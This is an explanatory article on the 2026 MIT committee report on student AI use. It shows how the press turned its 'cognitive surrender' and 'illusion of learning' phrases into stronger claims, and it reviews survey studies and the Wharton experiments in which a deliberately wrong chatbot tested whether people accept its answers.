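# The 2026 MIT report on student AI use and the claims of "cognitive surrender" and an "illusion of learning"

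## What the headlines said and what MIT published

On September 19, 2026, HuffPost Greece published *Έρευνα ΜΙΤ* by Κολυβά (2026), an article whose headline begins, in translation, "MIT study: artificial intelligence causes 'cognitive resignation' in students". The second half of the headline refers to an "illusion of learning", people's belief that they have learned something they cannot recall or do unaided. The article was about a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, code or images on request. From here on, "AI" means generative AI.

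The report is real and contains both ideas. A committee of professors, staff and students wrote it to advise MIT on teaching, after surveying people on campus and listening to them. The committee did not test what anybody had learned or how anybody thought, so the report is not the kind of study most readers would expect from the headline. There is now a fair amount of other research on whether AI has the effects in the headline, and some of it points the other way.

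The Greek phrase for the first effect, "cognitive surrender" in the English original, is *γνωστική παραίτηση*. *Γνωστική* means "cognitive", and *παραίτηση* is the ordinary word for resigning from a job or, more broadly, giving something up. The translator chose a softer word than *παράδοση*, which is used for an army's surrender, so a reader who translates the phrase back into English arrives at "cognitive resignation" or, more loosely, "cognitive disengagement". "Disengagement" can be confusing because education researchers use it differently, to mean putting less reflection, critical thinking and effort to understand into coursework.

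### From the committee to the front page

HuffPost Greece most likely got the story from The New York Times. On September 15, Times reporters Mark Arsenault, Dana Goldstein, Alan Blinder and Sarah Mervosh published an article on how divided universities are about AI. The Straits Times reprinted it a day later as *An MIT report warns AI is causing ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026). The Greek article has much of the same material, including the split among universities and New York City's limits on AI for younger pupils. Both points also appear in *“AI 쓰다 스스로 생각 안 해”⋯MIT, '인지적 항복' 경고* (정승필, 2026), a Korean summary that credits The New York Times.

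The report had been public for three weeks when the Times wrote about it. The committee dated it August 13, and MIT's president released it on August 25 with a letter to the campus, *AI and education* (Kornbluth, 2026). Kornbluth called the arrival of AI a "watershed" for MIT and higher education, and urged everyone to read the report. Neither her letter nor the one below it, from the provost, the chancellor and the chair of the faculty, mentions cognitive surrender or an illusion of learning.

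The first journalists to cover the report led with other topics. At the technology site Futurism, Landymore (2026), in *MIT Warns That AI Can Now Credibly Complete Pretty Much Any Undergrad*, led with the committee's statement that AI can give a credible answer to almost any written assignment in the undergraduate curriculum. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, covered the committee's advice on handwritten drafts and its opposition to capping top grades. By September 13, "cognitive surrender" had appeared in a headline, in an item from the Indian broadcaster NDTV that survives as CINA Radio's *‘Cognitive Surrender’* (2026). The phrase spread widely after the Times article, though journalists did not always present it as a finding. At GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, Carapezza (2026), in *‘Cognitive surrender’*, asked whether college students who use AI are really learning.

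### The passage itself

MIT (2026) is 38 pages long, and both phrases come from one sentence in section 2.7, "Augmentation not automation", the seventh of eight principles that the committee offers as a guide for MIT. The committee first writes that more capable AI makes it tempting to hand over "thinking" tasks, and students had told it that the temptation was strongest when a deadline was close. It then cites "early signals" that overreliance on chatbots can have significant bad consequences: weaker critical thinking, weaker memory, less confidence and less mastery.

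The committee's next sentence was the one widely quoted: "Getting the right answer from a chatbot can create the illusion of learning." In the same passage, it warned that a right answer can set off "cognitive surrender", which it explained as students falling back on AI "at the first hint of struggle". Neither phrase appears elsewhere in the report. The section then describes an economists' argument for AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them, and proposes that MIT's use of AI should likewise be "pro-learner".

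Both halves of that sentence use "can", so the committee is saying that these things happen to some students some of the time, without saying how many or how often. The sentence about early signals has no footnote, so readers cannot tell which studies the committee had in mind. The footnote for "cognitive surrender" cites a preprint, a paper posted before formal publication, by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school.

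MIT borrowed the term "cognitive surrender", which was already in circulation. *The evidence underneath*, an online review of research on AI and thinking that predates the MIT report, credits it to Shaw and Nave. Rismanchian, who studies how students practise mathematics, used it in July in an interview with FutureEd, an education think tank. The MIT committee also changed the meaning slightly. Shaw and Nave use the term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, while the report uses it for turning to AI too soon. The two often go together, but a student can ask early and check the answer carefully, or struggle for an hour and then copy the AI's answer.

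The committee was less guarded elsewhere. In its discussion of learning, it wrote that "many uses of AI deprive students of the opportunity to learn", and it later said that unthinking use of AI to finish assignments clearly diminishes what students learn. It also reported seeing signs on campus that AI was "undermining student mastery and confidence". A journalist who had read the whole report could fairly have called the committee alarmed. But these are the judgements of experienced teachers and students, and the report does not support them with measurements of learning.

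### What changed in the retelling

The Greek headline calls the document an *έρευνα* (a piece of research), while the article beneath it uses *έκθεση* (a report). The headline on the French technology site Developpez.com, which begins *Les élèves risquent l'abandon cognitif en s'appuyant sur l'IA*, likewise cites an "étude du MIT" (MIT study), although the site's own summary describes a "rapport" (report) by a committee of professors and students. The French headline also says that students' abilities are weakening "malgré de meilleures notes" (despite better grades), but the committee published no data on grades.

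Part of the explanation may be that MIT researchers had also published a study on a related subject. In 2025 they reported lower brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and MIT News notes that Goldstein, one of the four Times reporters, had covered that study for the Times too. With two worrying MIT documents in the news, it was easy to confuse them.

The word "can" disappeared at about the same point. The committee wrote that a right answer can trigger surrender; the Times reporters wrote that AI "is triggering" it, and the headline in the Straits Times reprint has "is causing". The HuffPost Greece headline uses *προκαλεί*, "causes", but the machine-written summary above the article is more careful and refers to researchers' concern about a "possible" (*πιθανή*) resignation. The Korean article kept "can" but joined the two halves of the sentence into a claim that students who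 lean on AI at the slightest difficulty can fall into the illusion that they have learned.

A Chinese version on the news portal ifeng changed the most. In *麻省理工学院新发现：人工智能正在导致学生“认知能力下降”*, 科技小蘑菇 (2026) announced a "new discovery" by MIT that AI is causing a decline in students' cognitive ability, which is a much larger claim than surrender. The writer credited MIT's researchers with naming the phenomenon. While describing trends in the report, the writer added that exam scores had fallen sharply because students struggle once AI is gone. After describing the 2025 brain-activity study, the writer concluded that two studies a year apart had confirmed each other.

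The MIT report contains no exam scores. The scores in the coverage appear to come from a study, cited in the Korean article, of about 26,000 secondary-school pupils in China. Their homework marks rose by 18% with AI, and their marks fell by 20% in exams without it. That study is evidence about learning and deserves attention, but the pupils were not MIT students and the MIT committee did not collect the data. The report also cannot confirm the brain-activity study, because the committee repeated that study's concerns without retesting its findings.

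### Who wrote the report, and how

The committee had eighteen members: twelve professors, the directors of MIT's libraries and of its Teaching and Learning Lab, two doctoral students and two undergraduates. Eric Klopfer, a professor of comparative media studies, and Sam Madden, a computer scientist, chaired it. Six members came from the department of electrical engineering and computer science. The other members' fields included anthropology, architecture, physics and accounting.

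In January 2026, MIT's chancellor, provost and chair of the faculty asked the committee to assess how instructors and students already use AI, identify good new approaches to teaching and assessment, and propose a policy on AI use. Their full charge gives more detail, including requests for a working definition of "AI literacy" and for advice on giving students equal access to the tools. On learning, they asked how students themselves judge the benefits and drawbacks of AI, but they did not ask the committee to find out whether students are learning less.

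The method suited the charge. According to Appendix A of the report, the committee met weekly through the spring, ran surveys, analysed policies at peer institutions and held listening sessions, with separate ones for undergraduates and graduate students. It also met the campus computing service, the disciplinary committee, the councils of MIT's schools and various people with relevant expertise. The whole effort took five months. (The members add that AI generated none of the report's text, though they used ChatGPT to look for repetition in early drafts and OpenAI's coding tool Codex for some of the graphs.)

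This is a sensible way to prepare policy advice quickly, and it allowed the committee to establish what people on campus do, what they have noticed and what they fear. The committee was open about which evidence was weaker. For instance, it had heard only "anecdotally" that fewer study groups were meeting in dormitories and libraries. It recommended that MIT begin tracking AI use and campus engagement, which suggests it had little systematic data.

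### A student and a problem set

Testing the claims in the headlines requires a few more ideas, which an example can help distinguish. Suppose a physics student has a problem set due at midnight. She has finished three problems and is stuck on the fourth.

A student might work out for herself which forces matter and let software do the algebra. This is cognitive offloading, handing part of a mental task to an outside aid such as a list, a calculator or a chatbot. *aiX Weekly* (2026), Columbia University's newsletter on AI in higher education, points out that offloading is normal and often useful. People write things down so they don't have to remember them, which frees their attention for harder work. The newsletter says the trouble starts when people offload the "generative act itself", the producing and revising through which a person comes to understand something. That act depends on the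 course, and in an algebra class the student would have offloaded the work she was there to learn.

She might instead paste in the whole problem and copy out the solution. If each line makes sense as she reads it, she may feel sure that she could now solve a similar problem alone. If she is wrong, that is the illusion of learning. If she then pastes in the fifth problem without trying it, that is cognitive surrender as the MIT committee uses the term. Shaw and Nave use it to mean handing in the chatbot's answer without checking it.

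Or she might spend half an hour on the fourth problem, try a method that fails and work out why it failed. Educators call this productive struggle, meaning effort that builds lasting understanding on a problem that is hard but within reach. The committee uses the phrase several times, and its central worry about AI is that busy students will use it to avoid this effort. The problem has to be within reach because a student who lacks the background can stare at it all evening and learn nothing. A good hint from a teaching assistant or a chatbot may make the struggle productive for her.

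Her mark on the problem set measures assisted performance, or how well she does with AI available. The exam three weeks later, taken without AI, measures unassisted performance, the usual test of whether she learned the material. The two can move in opposite directions. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people in which AI raised performance while people had it, but those people then did worse without it than people who had never used it. A claim that AI "improves results" or "harms learning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of performance the researchers measured.

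Researchers could ask the student in a survey how often she pastes in whole problems, why she does it and whether it bothers her. From a representative group's answers, they could learn how common a habit or a worry is, but not whether the habit lowered anyone's exam mark, because the heaviest users may have been behind or overloaded before they started using a chatbot. The illusion of learning is especially hard to detect by asking, because a student who has it will sincerely answer that she has learned the material.

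In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance. For example, half a class gets a chatbot and half does not, and then everyone takes the same test unaided. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other respect, so the researchers can attribute a difference in scores to the chatbot, allowing for luck. But experiments are narrow in scope. People in the experiments by Liu and colleagues used AI for about ten minutes, far less than a semester. And because the experimenters decided who would have AI, the results cannot show how often students choose to use it themselves. The Greek headline makes a claim about cause and a claim about what is happening to students in general, and it would need evidence for both.

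## What students report about themselves

In an appendix to the MIT report, the committee summarised three surveys in which people on campus described how they use AI and how they feel about it. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, ran the first in November 2025, with help from the Undergraduate Association and MIT's Institutional Research office. The committee ran the second in spring 2026. For the third, it added questions about AI to that spring's Quality of Life Survey, which MIT sends every two years to everyone who works or studies there.

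| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Frequent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student newspaper, fall 2025 | 1,002, including 659 undergraduates | 14.5% of undergraduates | 46% of undergraduates used language models daily |
| Committee, spring 2026 | 1,632 students, faculty and instructors | 12% | 46% of students used ChatGPT often or very often |
| Quality of Life, spring 2026 | About 8,200 from the main campus, including staff | Not given | 46% of undergraduates used AI tools often or very often |

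The three percentages are identical by coincidence, because the questions were different. A student who uses a language model three times a week, for example, might call that "often" or "occasionally". Still, the survey results are close enough to suggest that around half of MIT's undergraduates were frequent users. Another 30% told The Tech that they used language models a few times a week, which leaves about a quarter who used them a few times a month or less.

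Over 80% of the undergraduates who answered The Tech's survey used AI to study or to explain class material, about 70% used it for help with code, and over half used it for "completing coursework". For coursework, more than 40% used AI for inspiration or to check that their work was complete, while under 20% said they used its output, either nearly unchanged or as a draft to revise heavily. For coding, over half used the output in some form. The committee's own survey had similar results. Many students used AI for coding, searching, summarising and revising their writing, and fewer had it write new text from scratch.

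### Worry about overreliance

The figure closest to the Greek headline also comes from the student newspaper. Ninety per cent of undergraduates were somewhat or very concerned about overreliance on AI, and about two-thirds were very concerned. If the same students answered both questions, at least three-quarters of the daily users were at least somewhat concerned.

However, a student can worry about overreliance without relying on AI too much, and some of the comments The Tech printed were about other people. One lab assistant described students who let AI complete a line of code incorrectly and then asked the lab assistant why it didn't work. Another respondent worried about losing research skills and so used ChatGPT only for very specific questions about lectures.

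In the committee's survey, respondents broadly agreed that AI made them more productive and that they were becoming more dependent on it. They were divided on whether it helped them learn. The committee also listed possible concerns, including false statements by AI, ethics and the environment, and left a space for others. Of the 163 people who filled it in, 79 wrote about learning and cognitive development. They feared that people who relied on AI would lose critical thinking, writing ability, creativity or long-term skills. The next most common topic, with 34 responses, was the wider place of AI in education and society.

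Those 79 people are almost half of those who wrote comments and about 5% of all respondents, but neither percentage is an estimate of how many people at MIT share the fear. Many who share it may not have written about it. Some of the 79 were probably teachers, because the committee also surveyed faculty and instructors.

The Quality of Life Survey dealt more with morale. Respondents placed themselves on five-point scales between pairs of opposites, such as "replaceable" and "capable". Among undergraduates, 40% felt that AI made them more replaceable and 34% more capable. Among all respondents, 27% felt more replaceable and 40% more capable. Sixty per cent of all respondents thought AI made them more efficient, and 42% thought it improved their work, while 21% thought it made their work worse. Only 23% were optimistic about AI.

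None of these scales measures learning, and feeling replaceable may have as much to do with the job market as with coursework.

### Who answered

Of the people the committee invited, 12% answered the survey. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, have more reason to respond, so those who answered may differ from those who didn't. The Tech compared respondents' departments with enrolment and found that undergraduates matched the student body well. Among graduate students and postdocs, mechanical and aerospace engineers were overrepresented, while computer scientists, electrical engineers and mathematicians were underrepresented. The newspaper did not adjust its figures for this. A match by department is reassuring, but it can't show that respondents had typical opinions.

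The Quality of Life Survey probably suffers less from this problem, because AI was only one of its topics and people had other reasons to take part. Its response rate in 2024 was 43% overall and 38% among undergraduates, according to The Tech's *MIT administration releases results from 2024 Quality of Life survey* (2024). The committee gave no rate for 2026, but MIT was trying to raise it. MIT Chemical Engineering's *Make your voice heard!* (2026) urged members of the department to win a "friendly competition" with the rest of the School of Engineering for the highest rate. This survey is likely to represent MIT better than the others do, but it has the least information about learning.

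### What the committee heard

Much of the most worrying material in the MIT report came from outside these surveys. Instructors told the committee that policing AI use was damaging their relationships with students. Students complained of a double standard when instructors used AI for slides or grading but restricted it in assignments. The committee also wrote that "anecdotally" AI already seemed to be affecting students' well-being, with some coming to depend on it for schoolwork or emotional support and losing confidence and a sense of purpose.

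The committee did not consistently label anecdotal evidence as such. It called the decline in study groups anecdotal in one place, but in its principle on "augmentation" it stated outright that reliance on chatbots displaces them. Near the front of the report, it listed "increasing isolation" and weaker confidence among the signs of AI's effects on campus, without saying who had noticed them or how often. Someone who read only the opening pages could easily take these for survey results.

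The claim about office hours is harder to assess. According to the committee, AI has reduced attendance at office hours and participation in online discussions in less than three years. The committee did not call this anecdotal, but it gave no attendance figures and cited no source. The claim is plausible, because in an earlier survey of 326 Harvard undergraduates, a quarter of those who used AI said it partly replaced going to office hours and doing the required reading, according to The Decoder's *Harvard study shows LLMs are already deeply rooted in students' daily lives*. But the committee also noted that campus life had not fully recovered from the pandemic and that students across higher education report high levels of anxiety and loneliness. Either could also keep students away from office hours, so a documented fall in attendance would not be enough to show that AI caused it.

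The committee's conversations with students and the surveys seem to conflict on whether instructors' guidance on AI is clear. The committee wrote that students often find the guidance confusing. Yet 72% of undergraduates in the Quality of Life Survey agreed that MIT had given them adequate guidance, and over 75% told The Tech that their professors were clear about what they expected. Perhaps students with complaints were more likely to come to a listening session, or perhaps the rules are clear within each course but become confusing when a student takes several courses with different rules. Listening sessions are useful for discovering such problems, but they don't reliably show how common the problems are.

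### A model of trust, use and engagement

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at five North American universities. The researchers asked each student about several things so they could check whether the answers were related. They were interested in habits because a student who skips one hard problem with AI's help loses some practice, but one who does so routinely might become less willing to think hard about coursework in general.

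The researchers divided engagement with coursework into three habits. *Reflection* means keeping track of one's own understanding and noticing the gaps. *Need for understanding* is the wish to know why a procedure works. *Critical thinking* combines openness to other explanations with a readiness to question evidence. Because these habits can't be observed directly, the researchers asked students to rate several statements about each from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They combined the ratings into a score for each habit, giving more weight to the statements that were better indicators of it. They scored trust in AI and routine use of AI the same way.

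The researchers expected students who trust AI more to use it more, and students who use it more to show less of each habit. They estimated all these links together using partial least squares structural equation modelling, then repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the data to see how much the results varied.

The strength of each link is a path coefficient. It gives the expected difference in one score, in standard deviations (a common measure of spread), when another score is one standard deviation higher. The coefficient from trust to use was 0.64. From use to the three habits, the coefficients were:

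- −0.66 for reflection
- −0.41 for critical thinking
- −0.21 for need for understanding

A student whose AI use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about two-thirds of a standard deviation below average on reflection. By the usual conventions, this effect is large, the one for critical thinking is medium, and the one for need for understanding is small. Choudhuri and colleagues also saw the pattern without the model. When they sorted students into four equal groups by AI use, the median score for every habit fell with each step up in use.

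Multiplying the link between trust and use by the link between use and a habit gives the indirect link between trust and that habit. For critical thinking, 0.64 times −0.41 is −0.26, which matches the figure in the paper. The corresponding figures are −0.39 for reflection and −0.13 for need for understanding. Use accounted for nearly all of the association between trust and the habits, so in this model trust matters because students who trust AI more use it more often.

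A few of the printed confidence intervals, the ranges of values compatible with the data, have the wrong sign or do not include their own estimate, so the direction and rough size of the links are more reliable than the exact values. The model accounts for 65% of the variation among students in reflection, but only 19% in critical thinking and 16% in need for understanding.

### The students who like technology

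Choudhuri and colleagues also asked which students were most likely to disengage. To their surprise, students who enjoyed technology, were comfortable with risk or were confident with computers reported less of all three habits. STEM educators usually regard these traits as strengths.

Confident students used AI more, and heavier users reported less engagement, so confidence was indirectly linked to lower engagement. The indirect coefficients were small, from −0.05 to −0.17. The paper does not show that an hour with a chatbot harms confident students more than hesitant ones.

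The researchers then compared students early in their degrees with those further along, and students who had little experience of AI with those who had more. The links in the model were much the same in each group. They concluded that students can't be relied on to become careful users on their own, and suggested that teachers alternate between work with AI and work without it. For instance, students could generate code with AI, then repair and adapt it unaided in a supervised lab, which would quickly expose any gaps in understanding. This is a reasonable idea, but the survey did not test it.

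### What a single questionnaire leaves open

Choudhuri and colleagues collected all the answers at one time and report "associations rather than causation". They acknowledge that students with stronger views may have been more likely to take part, that what students report may differ from what they do, and that factors they did not measure may be involved. The setting was mostly American. They call the findings a starting point for theory and ask for studies that follow students over time. They are less careful in other parts of the paper. The title uses the word "impacts", and the discussion proposes a "cognitive debt cycle" (the 2025 MIT study of brain activity also uses the term "cognitive debt"), in which handing over work weakens students' habits and weaker habits lead them to hand over more. Answers collected at one time cannot show whether either change leads to the other.

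Neither the instructors nor the students were randomly sampled. The researchers recruited instructors at their own university and through conferences and professional networks, and those instructors passed the survey on to their classes, usually as an optional exercise. This matters less for a link between two answers than for a percentage, but it can still distort the link. If enthusiasts who rely on AI for everything and sceptics who pride themselves on thinking unaided were both more likely to respond than students in the middle, the link between use and engagement would look stronger than it is among students in general.

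It is also unclear how well self-ratings match the way students think. A student who says she questions evidence may seldom do so, and a reflective student may rate herself lower because she notices her lapses. Scores for reflection and for trust in AI were also closely related, at 0.84 on an index where the researchers' limit for treating two scores as distinct was 0.90. Both may partly reflect a general attitude towards AI. However, when the researchers tested whether one common factor could explain all the answers, it accounted for only about 27% of the variation, so a general attitude is unlikely to be the full explanation.

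Shame could distort the answers too. When Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed students, about 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The researchers showed this gap to other undergraduates, many of whom attributed it to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?*. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, noted that students might also be overestimating how much their peers use AI. At a liberal arts college, *Generative AI in Higher Education (2025)* found almost no gap. Students there estimated that 64.5% of their peers regularly used AI for schoolwork, and 62% said they used it at least occasionally themselves, though the question about their own use also covered uses outside schoolwork.

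If MIT students are similarly embarrassed, the 46% figures are too low. The problem is worse for the model, because students who want to look diligent may understate their AI use and overstate how much they reflect, while students who don't care how they look do neither. That would produce a negative link between use and reflection even if AI had no effect.

### Which comes first

Even if students answer honestly, the link could run the other way. Students who dislike effortful thinking have an obvious reason to use a tool that spares them the effort. *Differentiation under pressure*, a study of graduate students, points out that researchers have mostly examined how dependence on AI affects critical thinking, and seldom the reverse.

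In *From cognitive need to problematic use*, Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 452 university students twice to examine whether students' attitude to mental effort affects how they use AI. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking less in the first survey also felt more positive about using AI. Those positive feelings predicted a stronger wish to avoid difficulty in the second survey. That wish was associated with problematic use, meaning reliance that interferes with a student's daily life or academic work. This association was stronger for students under academic stress and weaker for those who knew how to judge AI's output. Two surveys give better evidence about direction than one, but the students had already used AI before the first survey, so it may already have influenced their attitude to effort.

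The two explanations could both be true. A heavy workload could also produce both answers, by leading students to use AI and leaving them less time to reflect.

In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) randomly assigned participants to write an argumentative text with or without access to ChatGPT. Afterwards, those with access reported less mental effort, attention and deep processing. Because assignment was random, this is evidence that AI can cause people to report less engagement with a task. But participants rated their own engagement, and writing with help should feel easier. A single session also can't show whether people become less inclined to think hard the next time.

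*Dependence on Generative Artificial Intelligence Among Medical Students* (2026), another one-time survey, found that students who depended more on AI had lower critical thinking scores, but the relationship was weak to small, and smaller than the one for reflection in the STEM survey. This may be partly because the researchers measured different things. Dependence is not the same as frequent use, and students who use AI frequently can use it in very different ways.

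Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-centred use of generative AI and later academic functioning*, tried to separate how students use AI from how often. They began with 1,200 students in Sichuan, China, and had complete answers from 788 after three rounds of surveys. They focused on the use of AI to clarify a task, get a hint when stuck, check reasoning or revise one's own work. Students who did more of this at the start later reported planning and monitoring their studies better. The coefficient was 0.345 after the researchers allowed for students' earlier study habits and how often they used AI. Better planning and monitoring predicted less procrastination and more engagement.

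That result is also observational, and conscientious students may simply use AI conscientiously. But it shows a weakness in asking only how often students use AI, since those who ask for hints and those who paste in whole problem sets may both tick "every day". *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking? (2026)*, published in October, still treats whether AI helps or hinders critical thinking as an open question whose answer depends on how people use it.

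## The Wharton experiments behind the term "cognitive surrender"

The MIT committee cites Shaw and Nave's January 2026 preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, for "cognitive surrender". It reports three experiments in which people could use a chatbot while solving short reasoning puzzles. The researchers had secretly set up the chatbot to be wrong about half the time, to see whether people would still accept its answers. The 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at the puzzles. Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand, which left them less freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

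### A third system

The title plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, intuitive and almost effortless, while System 2 is slow and deliberate. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave illustrated the difference with arithmetic. People know at once what two plus two is, but they have to work out 1,347 times 12. Most would rather not, and usually make the effort only if they are rewarded or suspect their first answer is wrong. Some people enjoy the effort, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition".

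Shaw and Nave accept that the two-system account is simple and has critics. They themselves object that it assumes all thinking happens inside a person's head. Their "Tri-System Theory" adds a System 3, which is reasoning carried out by software. They describe it as automated, based on large amounts of data, and responsive to the user. On the call, Nave said System 3 might upset the balance between the other two systems because AI can seem as analytical as System 2 but takes hardly more effort to use than System 1.

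The theory describes several routes from a question to an answer. In offloading, a person keeps reasoning and uses what the AI supplies in her own thinking. In surrender, she looks at the problem only briefly, then adopts the AI's answer without checking it. Mixed routes are also possible, such as checking an AI's answer before adopting it. Shaw and Nave treat surrender as both a single act and a general tendency, and they expect it to be more common when people are short of time, know little about the subject or trust AI highly.

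### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

Cognitive surrender is hard to observe when a chatbot is right, because someone who checks the answer before accepting it gives the same response as someone who doesn't check. Shaw and Nave therefore needed a chatbot that was sometimes wrong, and questions where an ordinary person could catch the mistake.

The Wharton researchers chose the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball.

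The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20.

Many people have seen this puzzle before, so Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles from an earlier paper by Manfredi and Nave. Each has a tempting wrong answer and a right answer that takes a little thought. The arithmetic is easy, and checking an answer takes far less time than finding one.

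### The rigged chatbot

For the first experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 359 people through a university laboratory. They randomly assigned 121 to work alone and gave the other 238 optional access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in the same window as the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. It behaved normally on any other subject.

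People with the chatbot opened it on slightly over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Nave considers the 31.5% the important result because it shows that bad advice left people worse off than having no chatbot, whereas anyone would expect good advice to help.

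The 80% figure for wrong answers overstates the harm, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one and many people would have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, the whole fall came from the 53% of puzzles on which they opened it, and accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points. On that assumption, for every 100 times people asked for help and got a wrong answer, they accepted it about 80 times but got the puzzle wrong only about 27 more times than they would have alone. This is still a large effect for a few lines of text that people could have checked in seconds.

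Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 among people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident. People without the chatbot were overconfident too, since they solved only 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved about 51% overall, so if the ratings are read as percentages, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot and about 20 without it.

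### Thirty seconds per puzzle

The second experiment tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people, most of them online. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one puzzle, which came at a random point and measured how well people did without help. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and the rest had no time limit.

The time limit reduced accuracy on the unaided puzzle from 46.9% to 32.6%. People under the limit opened the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for people without one, although Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to make people rely on it more. They also followed right answers less often (67% compared with 80%), perhaps because some of them ran out of time, which counted as a wrong answer. Both groups accepted wrong answers at about the same rate, a little under three-quarters of the time. Time pressure mainly made it harder to recover from a wrong answer.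 Under the limit, only about 6% of the people who asked for help and got a wrong answer rejected it and found the right one.

Under the time limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles on which it was set to be right and 12% of those on which it was set to be wrong. People who used it once or never solved 34%, about the same as people without a chatbot. Those with a chatbot chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but Shaw and Nave found no difference between them on a short intelligence test.

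This experiment is also the best evidence in the paper that surrender can be useful. People with half a minute and a reliable chatbot did about twice as well as people with the same time and no chatbot.

### Payment and feedback

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They recruited 450 people online and promised about half of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also told this group after every puzzle whether their answer was right. The others got neither these rewards nor feedback.

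People who received payment and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), so they had not become suspicious of everything it gave them. Shaw and Nave see this as a sign that people can start deliberating again when they have a reason to. The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more, because the same people received both.

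The improvement was smaller than it appears from the rejection rates. Payment and feedback also made people much better at solving puzzles alone. Accuracy on the unaided puzzle was 64.2% with payment and feedback and 42.4% without. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 45.5% and 30.7%, a drop of about 19 points for the paid group and about 12 for the unpaid group. Each person had only one unaided puzzle, so the difference between these drops may be due to chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller.

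This time people rated their confidence after each puzzle, before any feedback. They were more confident when they had the chatbot, and just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. They were still more likely to be right on the puzzles they felt surer about.

Shaw and Nave then combined the experiments and looked at every case in which someone had asked the chatbot for help and received a wrong answer. People accepted the wrong answer in 73% of these cases, rejected it and found the right one in 20%, and rejected it but were still wrong in 7%. Shaw and Nave counted the 73% as surrender and the 20% as offloading, but the data don't fully support either label. Someone who rejects the chatbot's answer and solves the puzzle herself has handed over little, if any, of the task. And someone who accepts a wrong answer may have read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing.

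### Trust and the liking for effort

After the puzzles, participants answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Trust was the stronger and more consistent predictor. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times higher for each additional standard deviation of trust. People who trusted AI more also opened the chat more often.

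The results for people who enjoy effortful thought were less consistent. In the first experiment, they opened the chat less often and did better on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. But once they had opened it, they followed its wrong answers about as often as anyone else, and the second experiment gave a similar result. The link between enjoying effortful thought and resisting wrong answers became clear only when Shaw and Nave combined all three experiments. In the combined data, people who did well on the two-minute intelligence test were also less likely to accept wrong answers.

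Participants answered the questions about trust after the puzzles. Having just relied on the chatbot without being told it was wrong might have led some of them to rate it as more trustworthy, which could explain some of the link between trusting the chatbot and following it.

### When copying pays

One objection is that it is sensible to follow a usually reliable adviser. Let *p* be the probability that a person solves a puzzle alone, and *q* the probability that the AI is right. Someone who copies every answer without checking will be right with probability *q*, so copying improves their chance of being right whenever *q* is greater than *p*.

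In the first experiment, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, and the chatbot was rigged to be right about half the time. Out of seven puzzles, the average person would solve about 3.2 alone and get about 3.5 right by copying every chatbot answer. Someone who could solve 80% of the puzzles alone would drop from 5.6 to 3.5 by copying. If the AI were right 90% of the time, copying would give either person 6.3.

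Participants did not copy everything, but their overall results fit this rule well. The last column's figure for the first experiment is the average of the scores when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong. The other figures come directly from Shaw and Nave.

| Group | Solved without the chatbot | Solved with the chatbot available |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
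| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

A chatbot that was wrong half the time improved people's results in four of the five groups. The exception was the group that solved 64% of the puzzles alone, the only one for which *p* was above 0.5. The gains are small, and most of the unaided figures are based on a single puzzle per person. Still, on balance the chatbot didn't make people less accurate, which will probably surprise anyone who has read only that it did.

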